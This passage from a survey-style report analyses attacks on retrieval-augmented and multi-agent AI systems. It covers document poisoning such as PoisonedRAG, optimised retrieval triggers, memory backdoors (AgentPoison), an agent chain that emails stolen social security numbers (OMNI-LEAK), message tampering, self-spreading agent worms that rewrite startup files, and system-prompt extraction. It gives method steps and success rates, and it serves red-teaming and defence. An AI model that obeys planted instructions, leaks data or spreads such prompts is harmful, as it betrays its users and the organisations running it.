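The attack works only if two conditions hold. The retriever must return the planted document for the victim's question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then act on the document as the attacker intended (the obedience condition, which some papers call the generation condition). A page that only repeats the question will rank high but contains nothing for the model to act on. A well-worded instruction may never reach the model if it isn't tied to a particular topic.

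### Five planted texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived both conditions and built the attack that most later work starts from. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, but can't read the store or query the target's model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever.

Each planted text joins two pieces, *S* ⊕ *I*. *I* is a passage of about 30 words that asserts the false answer. GPT-4 writes it, and the attacker checks it by giving a model the question with *I* as the only context. If the model doesn't give the false answer, GPT-4 writes another passage, and about two tries were usually enough. *S* is meant to make the text rank high. In the harder version, where the attacker lacks the retriever's parameters, *S* is just the question. An attacker who has the parameters can tune *S* further, but this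 made little difference in most of the tests.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three stores of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts, with 100 factual questions for each. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five passages. In the harder version, a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The lowest rate among the eight models tested was 88% in that version and 74% when the attacker tuned *S*, though all eight models are now old.

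The comparison with texts that meet only one condition is more informative than the headline rates. These are the results for the 2.7-million-text store, Natural Questions:

| What the attacker planted | Planted texts that the retriever returned | Questions that got the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

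On HotpotQA, whose questions are longer, the false passage alone succeeded every time. If a question is specific enough, a text that answers it will rank high without further manipulation.

The attack is less surprising than "five texts among millions" makes it sound. The attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five, so on average 4.8 of the passages the model read came from the attacker. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages to 50, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high given that the attacker supplied only a tenth of the text.

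### One document instead of five

Planting a single document is easier and attracts less attention than planting several, but *PoisonedRAG*'s method does much worse with only one. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method's success rate with one text was 58% on Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B. Zou and colleagues had reported 97% for the same model with five texts.

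*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question and reports that its attack, CorruptRAG, still outperformed earlier ones. This is hard because one false text has to outweigh several accurate ones. According to *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), most single-document attacks contradict the correct answer outright or tell the model to ignore it. Its own attack tries to lead the model to the false answer without openly disputing the true one. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents the false answer as an update to earlier knowledge, which makes the accurate passages look out of date. The attacker tests the document on their own model and never queries the target.

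These attacks have changed in response to filters. Including the victim's question in planted documents helps the system retrieve them, but Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, point out that such documents share the question's wording and cluster around it in vector space, so a filter can find them easily. Their attack leaves the question out, mixes the false content with harmless text and swaps some words to spread the documents' vectors apart. *InceptionRAG* (2026) argues against putting the whole false answer in one document, because such a text tends to be a statistical outlier or to conflict with the passages around it, which also helps a filter find it.

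### Getting an instruction retrieved

An injected instruction is harder to get retrieved than a false passage because it usually isn't about the subject of the user's question. A command to run a script, for instance, doesn't resemble a question about travel expenses. Many earlier tests of indirect injection avoided this problem, for example by making the attacker's email the latest one and having the user ask about the latest email. Chang and colleagues planted one text per question in 11 public collections and found that a bare instruction never reached the top five results.

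Their solution is to put a short string of tokens *x*, the trigger fragment, in front of the instruction *D*. They search for the *x* that maximises

*f*(*x*) = sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* ‖ *D*)),

where *q* is the victim's question, *E* is the embedding model and sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors. The search samples thousands of strings, keeps the fifth that score best, samples again with a preference for the tokens in those strings, and repeats. It needs only the access to the embedding model that any paying customer has, and a trigger for one of OpenAI's embedding models cost $0.21. In seven of the 11 collections, five to ten tokens put the text in the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens, for rates of 80% to 90%.

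The attacker needs to know or guess the embedding model. Triggers built on a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, while those built on OpenAI's model worked an average of 74% of the time across the target models.

The finding that plain injections never reach the model applies to text with no subject. A less sophisticated attacker could hide the instruction in a page that really is about travel expenses. The documentation of *raginject*, an open-source tool for testing RAG systems, describes such a test on a store of 3,914 pages. A copy of the best-matching page with an instruction inserted reached the top four results about half the time. With the question added at the top of the page, it did so in all 12 trials. The relevance of the surrounding text probably also explains why pasting in the question worked so well for Zou and colleagues, whose remaining text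 was on topic, and poorly for Chang and colleagues, who got about 20% with it on one collection.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether 11 models would obey an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. Most did so nearly every time. The researchers conclude that almost any language model would, but they tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Results varied much more when *raginject*'s developers gave 52 planted documents directly to five other models. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 90% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21%. A defensive system prompt raised those figures to 98% and 75%. The attacks differed from Chang's and none of the models is current, so the numbers don't rank today's products, but obedience clearly depends on the model and its instructions.

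### False answers, leaks and blocked answers

Attackers plant documents with three different aims, and each needs its own test.

A planted document can make a system give a false answer without containing any instructions. Training the model to ignore commands in retrieved text doesn't prevent this, because the document contains no commands and a RAG system is designed to base its answers on what it retrieves. Testers can measure success by checking whether the false answer appears in the output. Zou and colleagues compared this method with human judgement and found that it slightly overstated the success rate for GPT-4, at 97% against 92%. Testers also need to run the system without the planted document, to see whether it gives the false answer anyway. Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the clean system hadn't already given the attacker's answer.

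To test for a leak, the planted document contains instructions for the model to collect the other passages retrieved for the same question and pass them on. Some of *raginject*'s patterns try to make the model reveal other retrieved documents, and its default check looks for a marker string in the answer. Finding the marker shows that the model followed the instructions, but the text has only reached the victim, who was allowed to see it. The attack also needs a way to get the text from the victim to the attacker, and the tester still has to find out whether one exists.

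In Chang and colleagues' most serious test, the leak went beyond retrieved text. When a user asked a multi-agent system to summarise emails on a common topic, one planted email led GPT-4o to run a script that sent out SSH keys, which are files used to log in to servers. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of "over 80%" but the introduction gives "up to 80%", so 80% may be closer to the best case than the average.

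Blocking an answer may be the easiest of the three. Developers often tell a RAG model to say so when the passages don't contain the answer, as Zou and colleagues did in their test system. An attacker then only has to crowd out the useful passages. In the table above, planting the question alone counts as a failed attack because only 3% of the answers were the attacker's. But the planted texts took all five places, so the system had no evidence to answer from. It probably failed to answer many of the questions, and a test aimed at blocking would have counted those failures as successes. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) is about "soft-failure" attacks, in which the system fails without openly refusing. An owner would find these harder to notice than a sudden run of "I don't know".

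### Poisoning an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory of earlier tasks and how they solved them. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves similar ones and uses them as worked examples. In *AgentPoison*, Zhaorun Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three such agents by planting 20 entries among 23,000 in a driving agent's memory, four among 10,000 in a question-answering agent's knowledge base, and two among 700 in the memory of an agent for health records.

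Each planted entry pairs a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for the driving agent, with a task that contains a trigger phrase. The attacker searches for a phrase that moves any task containing it to a region of the vector space far from ordinary tasks and close to the planted entries. The agent therefore retrieves the planted entries when a task contains the phrase, and otherwise works almost normally.

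Chen and colleagues report a rate for each stage. The retrieved examples all came from the attacker in an average of 81.2% of cases. When retrieval succeeded, the agent chose the target action 59.4% of the time. The harmful end result, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all cases. The abstract's attack success rate of over 80% matches the retrieval rate, not the end-to-end rate. The abstract also gives the share of planted entries as below 0.1%, but for the health agent it was 0.29% (two in 700).

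The end-to-end rate is higher than the first two rates would suggest, since 81.2% of 59.4% is only 48%. Results for BadChain, a rival attack in the same comparison, suggest why. Against the question-answering agent with Llama 3 and one type of retriever, BadChain's entries filled the retrieval results in only 1.2% of cases and never led to the target action, yet its end-to-end rate was 45.1%. That agent answered only 51% of questions correctly with no attack, so the end-to-end figure probably includes many ordinary mistakes. AgentPoison's 72.5% in the same setting looks less impressive beside BadChain's 45.1%.

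AgentPoison also assumes a lot of access. The attacker writes directly into the memory, and someone has to get the trigger phrase into the user's request. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does not alter the user's request but still assumes access to the memory store.

Recent work gives the attacker a more plausible way in. In the attacks that *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) examines, the agent reads hostile text through a tool, such as a web search, and saves it to memory itself. *MemoryDojo* (2026) turns this into a benchmark. After session *t*, the memory becomes

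*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ),

where *τ*ₜ is the record of the session and *U* is whatever the memory system does to extract, merge and store it. The attacker changes a tool result but not the user's requests, the memory system or later tool results. This adds a condition before retrieval and obedience, because the memory system has to store the hostile text in a form that still works. Testers need to run several sessions to see the effect, and a test that ends with the first will miss it.

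### Plant, query, check, remove

Red teams can run the same kind of test on their own pipeline. With *raginject*, the owner supplies one function that adds a document to the store and another that deletes it. For each prepared attack, the tool then works through five steps:

1. It adds the planted document under a known identifier.
2. It asks an ordinary question through the system's normal interface.
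3. It looks for the identifier among the sources that the system returns with its answer.
4. It checks whether the answer shows that the model obeyed.
5. It deletes the document.

The store should be a staging copy, because a crash partway through can leave attack documents behind. The tester also has to make sure the system can retrieve the new document. In LlamaIndex, a popular RAG framework, a query engine built before the tester plants the document will never retrieve it, and the tester could mistake that for a good defence.

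Some tests skip retrieval, so they measure only whether the model follows injected instructions. The context-injection example in Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* puts the malicious text directly in the prompt, as *raginject* does in its default mode.

Merging the two conditions into one success rate causes trouble even when the test covers both. Suppose a red team plants 100 documents in each of two invented help desks:

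| | Help desk A | Help desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents planted | 100 | 100 |
| Documents the retriever returned | 20 | 100 |
| Documents the model obeyed | 18 | 18 |
| Merged success rate | 18% | 18% |
| Obedience once retrieved | 90% | 18% |

A and B have the same merged success rate, 18%, but A's model follows almost every planted instruction it reads, and only the retriever's ranking has protected it. An attacker who learns to write documents that rank high could raise the success rate against A to about 90%, while the rate against B would stay at 18%. A's owners should start by fixing the model and its instructions, while B's owners should find out why their retriever returns every planted document.

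*raginject* reports the stages separately for this reason. In an example from its documentation, the system retrieved 19 of 52 documents and the model obeyed 11 of those, so 21% of the attempts succeeded from end to end. The tool leaves the 33 documents that never reached the model out of its score, because counting them as blocked would suggest that the system resists 79% of attacks.

Step 4 can count refusals as successful attacks, because a search for a marker string also matches when a model refuses and names the string in its explanation. In *raginject*'s tests, this lowered one model's score by eight points but did not lower the scores of two others. Promptfoo's example similarly fails any answer that contains the words "account balance", even if the answer is a refusal to disclose one. A second model can recheck the apparent successes, and a person should read them before anyone reports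 a finding.

### Do chosen questions and small indexes inflate the results?

In most of these studies the attacker knows the victim's exact question in advance, but real users phrase questions differently. Zou and colleagues planted their documents and then had GPT-4 rephrase each question. Success fell from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79% on the three stores, so the attack depends only partly on exact wording. Success fell further, to between 52% and 72%, with an agent that wrote its own search queries. For many systems, attackers can also guess what users will ask. For example, company help desks are often asked how to reset a password.

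The attack had little effect on questions it did not target, though. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 such questions in the harder version of the test, the system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. Someone who wants to corrupt a whole subject would therefore have to plant text for each likely question. The attack rates also come mostly from factual questions with short answers.

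Index size is a weaker objection. Zou and colleagues got success rates of 94% to 100% with 21 million Wikipedia passages, and Chang and colleagues found no relation between a collection's size and its vulnerability, although almost anything will reach the top five in a store of a few dozen documents, as *raginject*'s documentation warns. (Chang and colleagues list the medical collection NFCorpus at 36,000 documents, ten times Zhang and colleagues' count, but the results from their largest collections are enough to support the finding.) Success depended instead on how closely the fifth-best honest document matched the question. On the web collection MS MARCO, the average similarity of that document was 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A company is therefore most exposed on questions that its own documents answer badly, and a red team should include some of those.

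There is less evidence on filters. The closest method to a reranker that Zou and colleagues tested is CRAG, which assesses whether retrieved passages are relevant before the model uses them. CRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 91–99% to 74–78%. This modest improvement is unsurprising because the planted texts are relevant to the question. A reranker might do better against Chang and colleagues' triggers, which they tune to one embedding model and which transfer poorly to some others.

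Removing exact duplicates had no effect on *PoisonedRAG*, because GPT-4 words each planted text differently. A filter that looks for near-duplicates might work better, since all five texts open with the same question. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar documents and discards suspicious groups. It reduced the success of their attack but also made the system substantially worse at questions that depend on retrieval.

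Live web search remains the largest gap in these tests. The Wikipedia test used a copy from December 2018, and Chang and colleagues measured retrieval on fixed benchmark collections, despite the words "in the wild" in their title. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but on the live site an editor may undo the change before anyone asks the targeted question. A search engine also has to find the attacker's page and may rank pages by reputation and age as well as meaning. People put injections on public web pages, but a system's owner can't use retrieval rates from a fixed collection to determine how often a search tool would return one.

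## Laboratory tests: attacking agents that pass work to one another

When one agent reads outside text and another sends email, an injected instruction has to survive at least one handover before it can do damage. Agents usually rewrite what they have read before passing it on.

### How a department name led to stolen records

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small version of a common office system. An orchestrator takes employees' questions and can call two other agents. An SQL agent turns questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a notification agent writes and sends emails. The database has a public table with facts such as each employee's department, and a private table with social security numbers. Only privileged users can reach the private table. For anyone else, the SQL agent can't query it or see that it exists.

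The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker writes an instruction into the public table, in the field for a department's name.
2. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The SQL agent reads the field while looking up the answer.
3. The SQL agent follows the instruction and fetches the social security numbers from the private table.
4. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to email them to a certain address, and the orchestrator passes the request on to the notification agent.
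5. The notification agent emails the numbers to the attacker.

The access control worked as designed throughout. Like document permissions, it checked the rights of the person asking, but not who had written the text that prompted the query. The attacker could not have obtained the numbers by asking for them directly, however the request was worded.

David C's privilege rule would have stopped the attack at step 3. The SQL agent would have lost access to the private table as soon as it read a field that the attacker could edit, but it would also have lost access during many legitimate requests that need both tables. Naik and colleagues instead recommend checking data on entry, monitoring each message between agents and alerting a person to anything suspicious, but they leave testing defences to later work.

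They also leave open how the instruction gets into the table, but suggest it could come from a junior employee who can add rows or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically. The customer is more worrying because they don't need an account inside the company.

### What 3,000 runs per model showed

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks. In some, the attacker claims that the request can't go ahead until the numbers have been sent. In others, the attacker cites an audit or a policy, or demands a fixed layout for the answer. One attack combines these tactics. Each attack has an explicit version, which names the private table and column, and an implicit version for an attacker who doesn't know how the database is organised. They ran both versions with five harmless questions and three sizes of database (5, 20 and 100 rows per table), and repeated each combination ten times, for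 a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the right numbers reached the exact address the attacker had given.

The results show the number of runs per successful attack, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system. Each cell gives figures for the small, medium and large databases, in that order, and each figure is based on 500 runs.

| Model used for all agents | Explicit attacks | Implicit attacks |
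|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, none, none | none, none, none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none, none, none | none, none, none |

(An appendix to the paper gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini's last figure.)

Larger databases were no safer. Naik and colleagues also conclude that hiding the database's layout adds little protection. This holds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but implicit attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded only about a third to a half as often as explicit ones. No attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3,000 runs. Even if those runs had been independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about one in 1,000, and they were not independent because they reused the same ten attacks.

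The averages don't show how widely success rates varied between attacks. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with the large database, explicit attacks that cited a policy succeeded in about one in four runs, while those that demanded a fixed layout succeeded in about one in 38. An attacker who knows the model, or who can plant several texts, would succeed more often than the table suggests.

On the other hand, the five questions make it easy for the SQL agent to find the planted text. All of them concern departments, and one asks for the longest department name, which would almost certainly be the attacker's paragraph. The rates therefore mostly measure how often the system obeys the planted text once it has been retrieved. Estimating the time until a leak would also require knowing how often real employees' questions retrieve the planted row.

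The attacks also disrupted ordinary work. With the medium database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of the harmless questions correctly when there was no attack and 63% when the table contained an explicit attack. An employee who asks about a department and gets a strange reply about an audit might report it, but the email may already have been sent.

All five models date from 2025 and have newer successors, and none of the agents' system prompts warned against instructions hidden in data. The rates are therefore a poor guide to a current product with such warnings.

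### A careful model above a careless one

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record depended on what the attacker asked for. Naik and colleagues also tested systems without a notification agent. In these tests, the attacker planted text instructing the SQL agent to copy the social security numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them later. Explicit attacks of this kind succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 about once in every 9 to 15 runs.

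The wording was otherwise almost the same as in the email version. In a log from the email version, the model called the planted text malicious and ignored it, but in a log from the copying version, it took the text for a genuine message that was blocking its query. Naik and colleagues suggest that training against phishing had taught the model to distrust unfamiliar email addresses, but they didn't test this. The copying attack also shows that restricting email isn't enough to prevent leaks, because data can leak through any place where a privileged agent can write and an outsider can read.

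Another experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini for the agents below it. The email attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 runs, depending on the database and the version of the attack. When GPT-4.1 mini reported back, it paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid the attacker's goal, so the orchestrator received what looked like an ordinary request.

When the models swapped roles, the attack never succeeded in four of the six conditions. In the other two, it succeeded once in 84 runs and once in 250. In this pair, the model that read the untrusted text first mattered far more than the one in charge. A company that saves money by putting a strong model in charge of cheaper ones would have the more dangerous arrangement.

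An attacker can use the same route through an orchestrator to do worse than leak data. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that an attacker can make an orchestrator send work to the wrong agent and misuse its tools, until the system runs the attacker's code. Chang and colleagues stole login keys in a similar way, through a planted email.

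### Altering messages on their way between agents

An attacker who can change the messages between agents doesn't need to plant anything. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this attack Agent-in-the-Middle. (The He behind the SECRET attack is a different researcher.) The attacker intercepts everything sent to one agent, the victim, but can't interfere with the other agents, their tools or the rest of the traffic. The attacker knows the task but not how the system is organised.

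A separate language model does the attacker's work. At each exchange *t*, it produces a new instruction for the victim,

*I*ₜ = *A*(*I*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *G*),

where *A* is the attacking model, *I*ₜ₋₁ is its previous instruction, *M*ₜ is the set of messages it has just intercepted and *G* is the attacker's goal. It judges from the messages how well the last instruction worked and adjusts the next one. The victim's replies then carry the effect to the other agents.

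He, Lin and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-4o on two popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen and Camel. They arranged the agents in four ways. In a chain, each agent hears only from the one before it. In a tree, the lower agents discuss the problem and report upwards. In a complete network, everyone talks to everyone. In a random network, the connections change with each task. The attacker's goals were to change the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, to add a function that scans the user's files to a piece of code, or to make the system refuse to work. These are average success rates over both frameworks and the relevant sets of tasks, in per cent:

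| Goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 85 | 47 | 59 | 51 |
| Unwanted code | 97 | 92 | 95 | 77 |
| Refusal to work | 92 | 83 | 90 | 78 |

The chain was the most vulnerable arrangement for every attack goal. Its final agent sees only what the previous agent passes on, whereas in the other arrangements honest messages can still contradict the victim. The difference is greatest when the attack aims to produce wrong answers, which another agent can recognise as wrong. He, Lin and colleagues suggest that other agents have less reason to object to an extra function, because the program still does its job.

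The arrangements also differed in the number of agents, how far the victim was from the final answer, and who gave that answer. In the complete and random networks, a separate judge model read the whole discussion and decided the final answer. Because of these differences, the table can't show how much of the chain's weakness comes from its shape alone. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded every time against MetaGPT, a system that writes software with agents arranged in a line.

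Few attackers could get into this position. He, Lin and colleagues consider agents that run on different servers and communicate over a network where someone can eavesdrop. Ordinary web encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading or changing that traffic, and agents running inside one program may send nothing over a network at all. The realistic attackers already handle the messages, and include a dishonest administrator, an intruder on the server that queues the messages, and the operator of an outside gateway through which a company routes its agents' traffic. If messages were signed and the receiving agent checked the signatures, it would detect changes by any of these attackers unless they could also get the signing keys.

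### Finding a route from the outside

In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) believe that attackers can seldom intercept messages in practice. In their own attack, TOMA, the attacker can only ask the system questions through its public interface and put content on a web page or in a document that one of the system's agents will read.

The attacker first maps the system by sending a harmless request with a form attached and asking every agent that handles the request to add its name and role. If the agents comply, the final answer lists them in order. The attacker then chooses a route from an agent that reads outside content to one with useful powers, and plants text that looks like a legitimate subtask, with a layer for each agent on the route. In Liang and colleagues' example, the browser agent passes the subtask to a supervisor, which passes it to a planner, which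 tells a file manager to delete a file.

To choose the route, they give each agent *i* a contamination value *T*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and update it in rounds:

*T*ᵢ(*t*) = *T*ᵢ(*t*−1) + (1 − *T*ᵢ(*t*−1)) · *m*ᵢ(*t*)ᵖ,

where *m*ᵢ(*t*) is the average contamination, in the previous round, of the agents that send messages to *i*, and *p* is a number above 1 that weakens small doses. In an example with *p* = 1.4, an agent whose only source is fully contaminated becomes fully contaminated itself in one round. An agent with one contaminated source out of three reaches only (1/3)¹·⁴, or about 0.21, though the value climbs in later rounds. The formula fits the pattern in the Agent-in-the-Middle results, where the chain did worst. It remains a planning aid, because a real agent doesn't average its sources and may obey a single one completely.

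TOMA succeeded in 40% to 78% of attempts across three frameworks and five arrangements of agents. It succeeded in 85% of attempts across 20 scenarios on a research application and a trading application. Keeping the arrangement secret gave little protection because the agents disclosed it when asked. An outsider who can't question a company's internal system can map their own copy if the company uses an open-source product.

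### Prompts that spread themselves

A self-spreading prompt makes each agent that reads it pass it on, so the attacker has to reach only one agent. Morris II, an early example, targeted email assistants that use RAG. The attacker's email enters the assistant's document store. When the assistant later retrieves that email to draft a message, it copies the hostile text into the draft, and the sent message carries the text to the recipient's assistant. The spread ends when the assistants stop retrieving the email.

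Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, applied the idea to agents that exchange messages directly, with no orchestrator. Naik and colleagues think a similar infection could work in systems where the agents don't know of each other and everything has to pass through an orchestrator.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that its owner runs on their own machine. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who built LeakDojo.) OpenClaw can run commands, edit files and take part in group chats, and the project counted over 40,000 active copies in April 2026. It loads a file of standing instructions each time it starts, so an attack that writes itself into that file survives every restart.

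To spread the worm, an infected agent in a group chat asks another agent to add some steps to its startup file. If the second agent agrees, it runs a harmful command the next time it starts and sends the same request to agents it meets later. The request arrives as a link to a web page, a recommendation of an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or the full text pasted into the chat. The harmful commands collected information about the machine, wasted its computing power or fetched further orders from the attacker's server.

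Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of route, command and model, 2,250 in all. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation. A trial succeeded only if the victim changed its file, ran the command after a restart and then included the attack in its reply to a routine message. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Route | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GLM-5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Kimi K2.5 | All |
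|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 66 | 73 | 39 | 42 | 37 | 51 |
| Marketplace add-on | 91 | 89 | 90 | 87 | 53 | 82 |
| Text in the chat | 96 | 71 | 39 | 39 | 31 | 55 |
| Overall | 84 | 78 | 56 | 56 | 40 | 63 |

These models are newer than those in OMNI-LEAK, but most still followed a stranger's request to change their own standing instructions. The researchers installed the malicious add-ons in advance, so the 82% figure for add-ons doesn't show whether one would pass the marketplace's malware scan.

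The paper also claims that the choice of harmful command made no difference to the success rate, but its own results contradict this. When the attack text arrived in the chat, the version that collected information succeeded against GLM-5 in 62% of trials, while the version that fetched further orders succeeded in 16%.

To measure the spread, Zhang, Wei and colleagues started 90 chains and followed each for up to five hops between agents. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, because every victim received an identical copy. Chains that used pasted text averaged 3.0, because each agent reworded the text as it passed it on, and an order from a coordinator weakened into a suggestion from a peer. These chains apparently ran on MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and its most compliant, so the results are probably close to the worst case.

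An agent can spread the attack without running the harmful command itself. Kimi K2.5 changed its startup file in 65% of trials and passed the attack on in 55%, but it ran the harmful command in only 48%, because it often refused suspicious commands after the restart. An owner who looks only for harmful commands would miss cases where the agent only spread the attack.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than the paper implies. The attack success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after up to three, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues conclude that persistence wears down a model's defences. But if each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, about 90% of attacks would have succeeded within three attempts. The smaller increase suggests that some combinations of route and command kept failing.

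The paper's most dramatic figures are projections. It multiplies the success rate by an assumed five contacts per agent in each round, which gives 4.2 new infections per infected agent for MiniMax-M2.5, and then calculates how quickly the worm would take over 40,000 copies. In the laboratory test, the copies ran on one machine and communicated through a simulated chat service. Nobody has measured how many deployed copies share a channel with five others. Microsoft's test with relayed messages was closer to real conditions because it took place on a live network of agents.

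OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang, Wei and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on. The researchers also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, and reported similar infection rates.

### Reaching agents that users never see

In many systems, a user talks only to a coordinator, which picks a sub-agent and rewrites the request for it. An attacker targeting a particular sub-agent has to get the coordinator to choose that sub-agent and leave the hostile wording intact. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to do this. One rewrites a known attack to make the sub-agent reveal its hidden system prompt, and the other wraps the result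 in text meant to get the coordinator to pass it on intact to that sub-agent.

Reinforcement learning means that a model tries many outputs and learns from a score. The rewriting model's score is

*R* = ½ · [1 − Lev(*y*, *s*) / max(|*y*|, |*s*|)] + ½ · exp(−3 · ||*y*| − |*s*|| / |*s*|),

where *s* is the sub-agent's system prompt, *y* is its answer, |·| is length in words and Lev counts the words one would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. An answer that reproduces a 100-word prompt but leaves out ten words scores about 0.82. The wrapping model gets a similar score for how much of the attack survives the coordinator's rewriting, or zero if the request goes to the wrong sub-agent.

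The tests covered seven kinds of sub-agent, such as coding and translation, all instructed to refuse such requests. Jia and colleagues' attack extracted the prompt in 62% to 89% of cases, against at most 28% for three earlier methods designed for single models. Better routing explains only part of the gap. The best earlier method reached the intended sub-agent in 62% of cases on average and extracted the prompt in 21%, or about a third of the cases in which it reached the sub-agent. Jia and colleagues' attack reached the sub-agent in 99% of cases and extracted the prompt in 81%.

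The attacker saw only final answers during the test, but training took place on a stand-in system that showed which sub-agent received each request and in what form. All the target systems ran on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Jia and colleagues tried the attack on four models other than the one used in training, the average success rate fell to between 48% and 64%. A system prompt is also less sensitive than a customer's records, although it may describe tools and rules that help with the next attack.

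Much cruder methods can also reach a hidden agent. For *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) built a small system on A2A in which a root agent could call an agent that held a secret key. A single request to ignore confidentiality failed in all five runs. When they repeated the request up to 15 times per run, the key leaked in three of five runs.

Qiao and colleagues read this as evidence that repetition overcomes an agent's instructions, but chance could produce the same result. If each request had a 6% chance of working, at least one of 15 independent requests would work about 60% of the time, and five single requests would most likely all fail. The sample is tiny and the model, Llama 3 8B, is old.

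The same team tested how a model chooses between agent cards. They gave 106 requests to book plane tickets to GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and added the card of a malicious agent to the list. The models chose a card about 98% of the time when its description was more positive than its rival's, and about 90% of the time when it repeated the same description three times. None of these cards contained an injected instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would have passed them all.

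### Does a safe agent make a safe system?

Naik and colleagues argue that a model's safety as a single agent is weak evidence of its safety in a multi-agent system. Their comparison of four setups supports this, but it doesn't show that adding agents makes a system more dangerous. The table gives the number of runs per successful attack for implicit attacks on the medium database. The attack copies data into the public table in the first two setups and sends an email in the other two, so results are comparable only within each pair.

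| Model | Copying: SQL agent alone | Copying: with orchestrator | Emailing: basic system | Emailing: with two more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 450 | none | none |

Putting an orchestrator above the SQL agent made GPT-4.1 clearly more vulnerable. Across all three databases, the attack succeeded about 8 times in 1,500 runs without the orchestrator and about 31 times with it. This may be because the orchestrator is instructed to follow up on unclear replies, which gives the planted text another chance to work. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly less vulnerable with the orchestrator. It also became about half as vulnerable to the email attack when Naik and colleagues added a report agent and a calendar agent. The figures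 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are based on one or two successful attacks each, too few to support a conclusion.

In other tests, extra agents hindered attacks. Liang and colleagues tried two existing attacks that had succeeded in 37% to 77% of attempts against single agents, and neither succeeded in any attempt against three multi-agent systems. That comparison overstates the protection, because clicking on a malicious pop-up or giving a wrong answer seems to have counted as success against a single agent, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to make it do something like delete a file. In Paul and Nandy's six-agent system, the four attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 26% to 36% of attempts, and the four through tool outputs in 38% to 48%. Qiao and colleagues also ran a group chat in which one agent leaked its secret, but the others didn't repeat it.

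These obstacles mostly stop attacks written for a single agent. Success rates were high again when Liang and colleagues wrote a text for the whole route, and when Jia and colleagues trained a model to get past the coordinator. A red team that reuses single-agent attacks may therefore report a multi-agent system as safer than it is.

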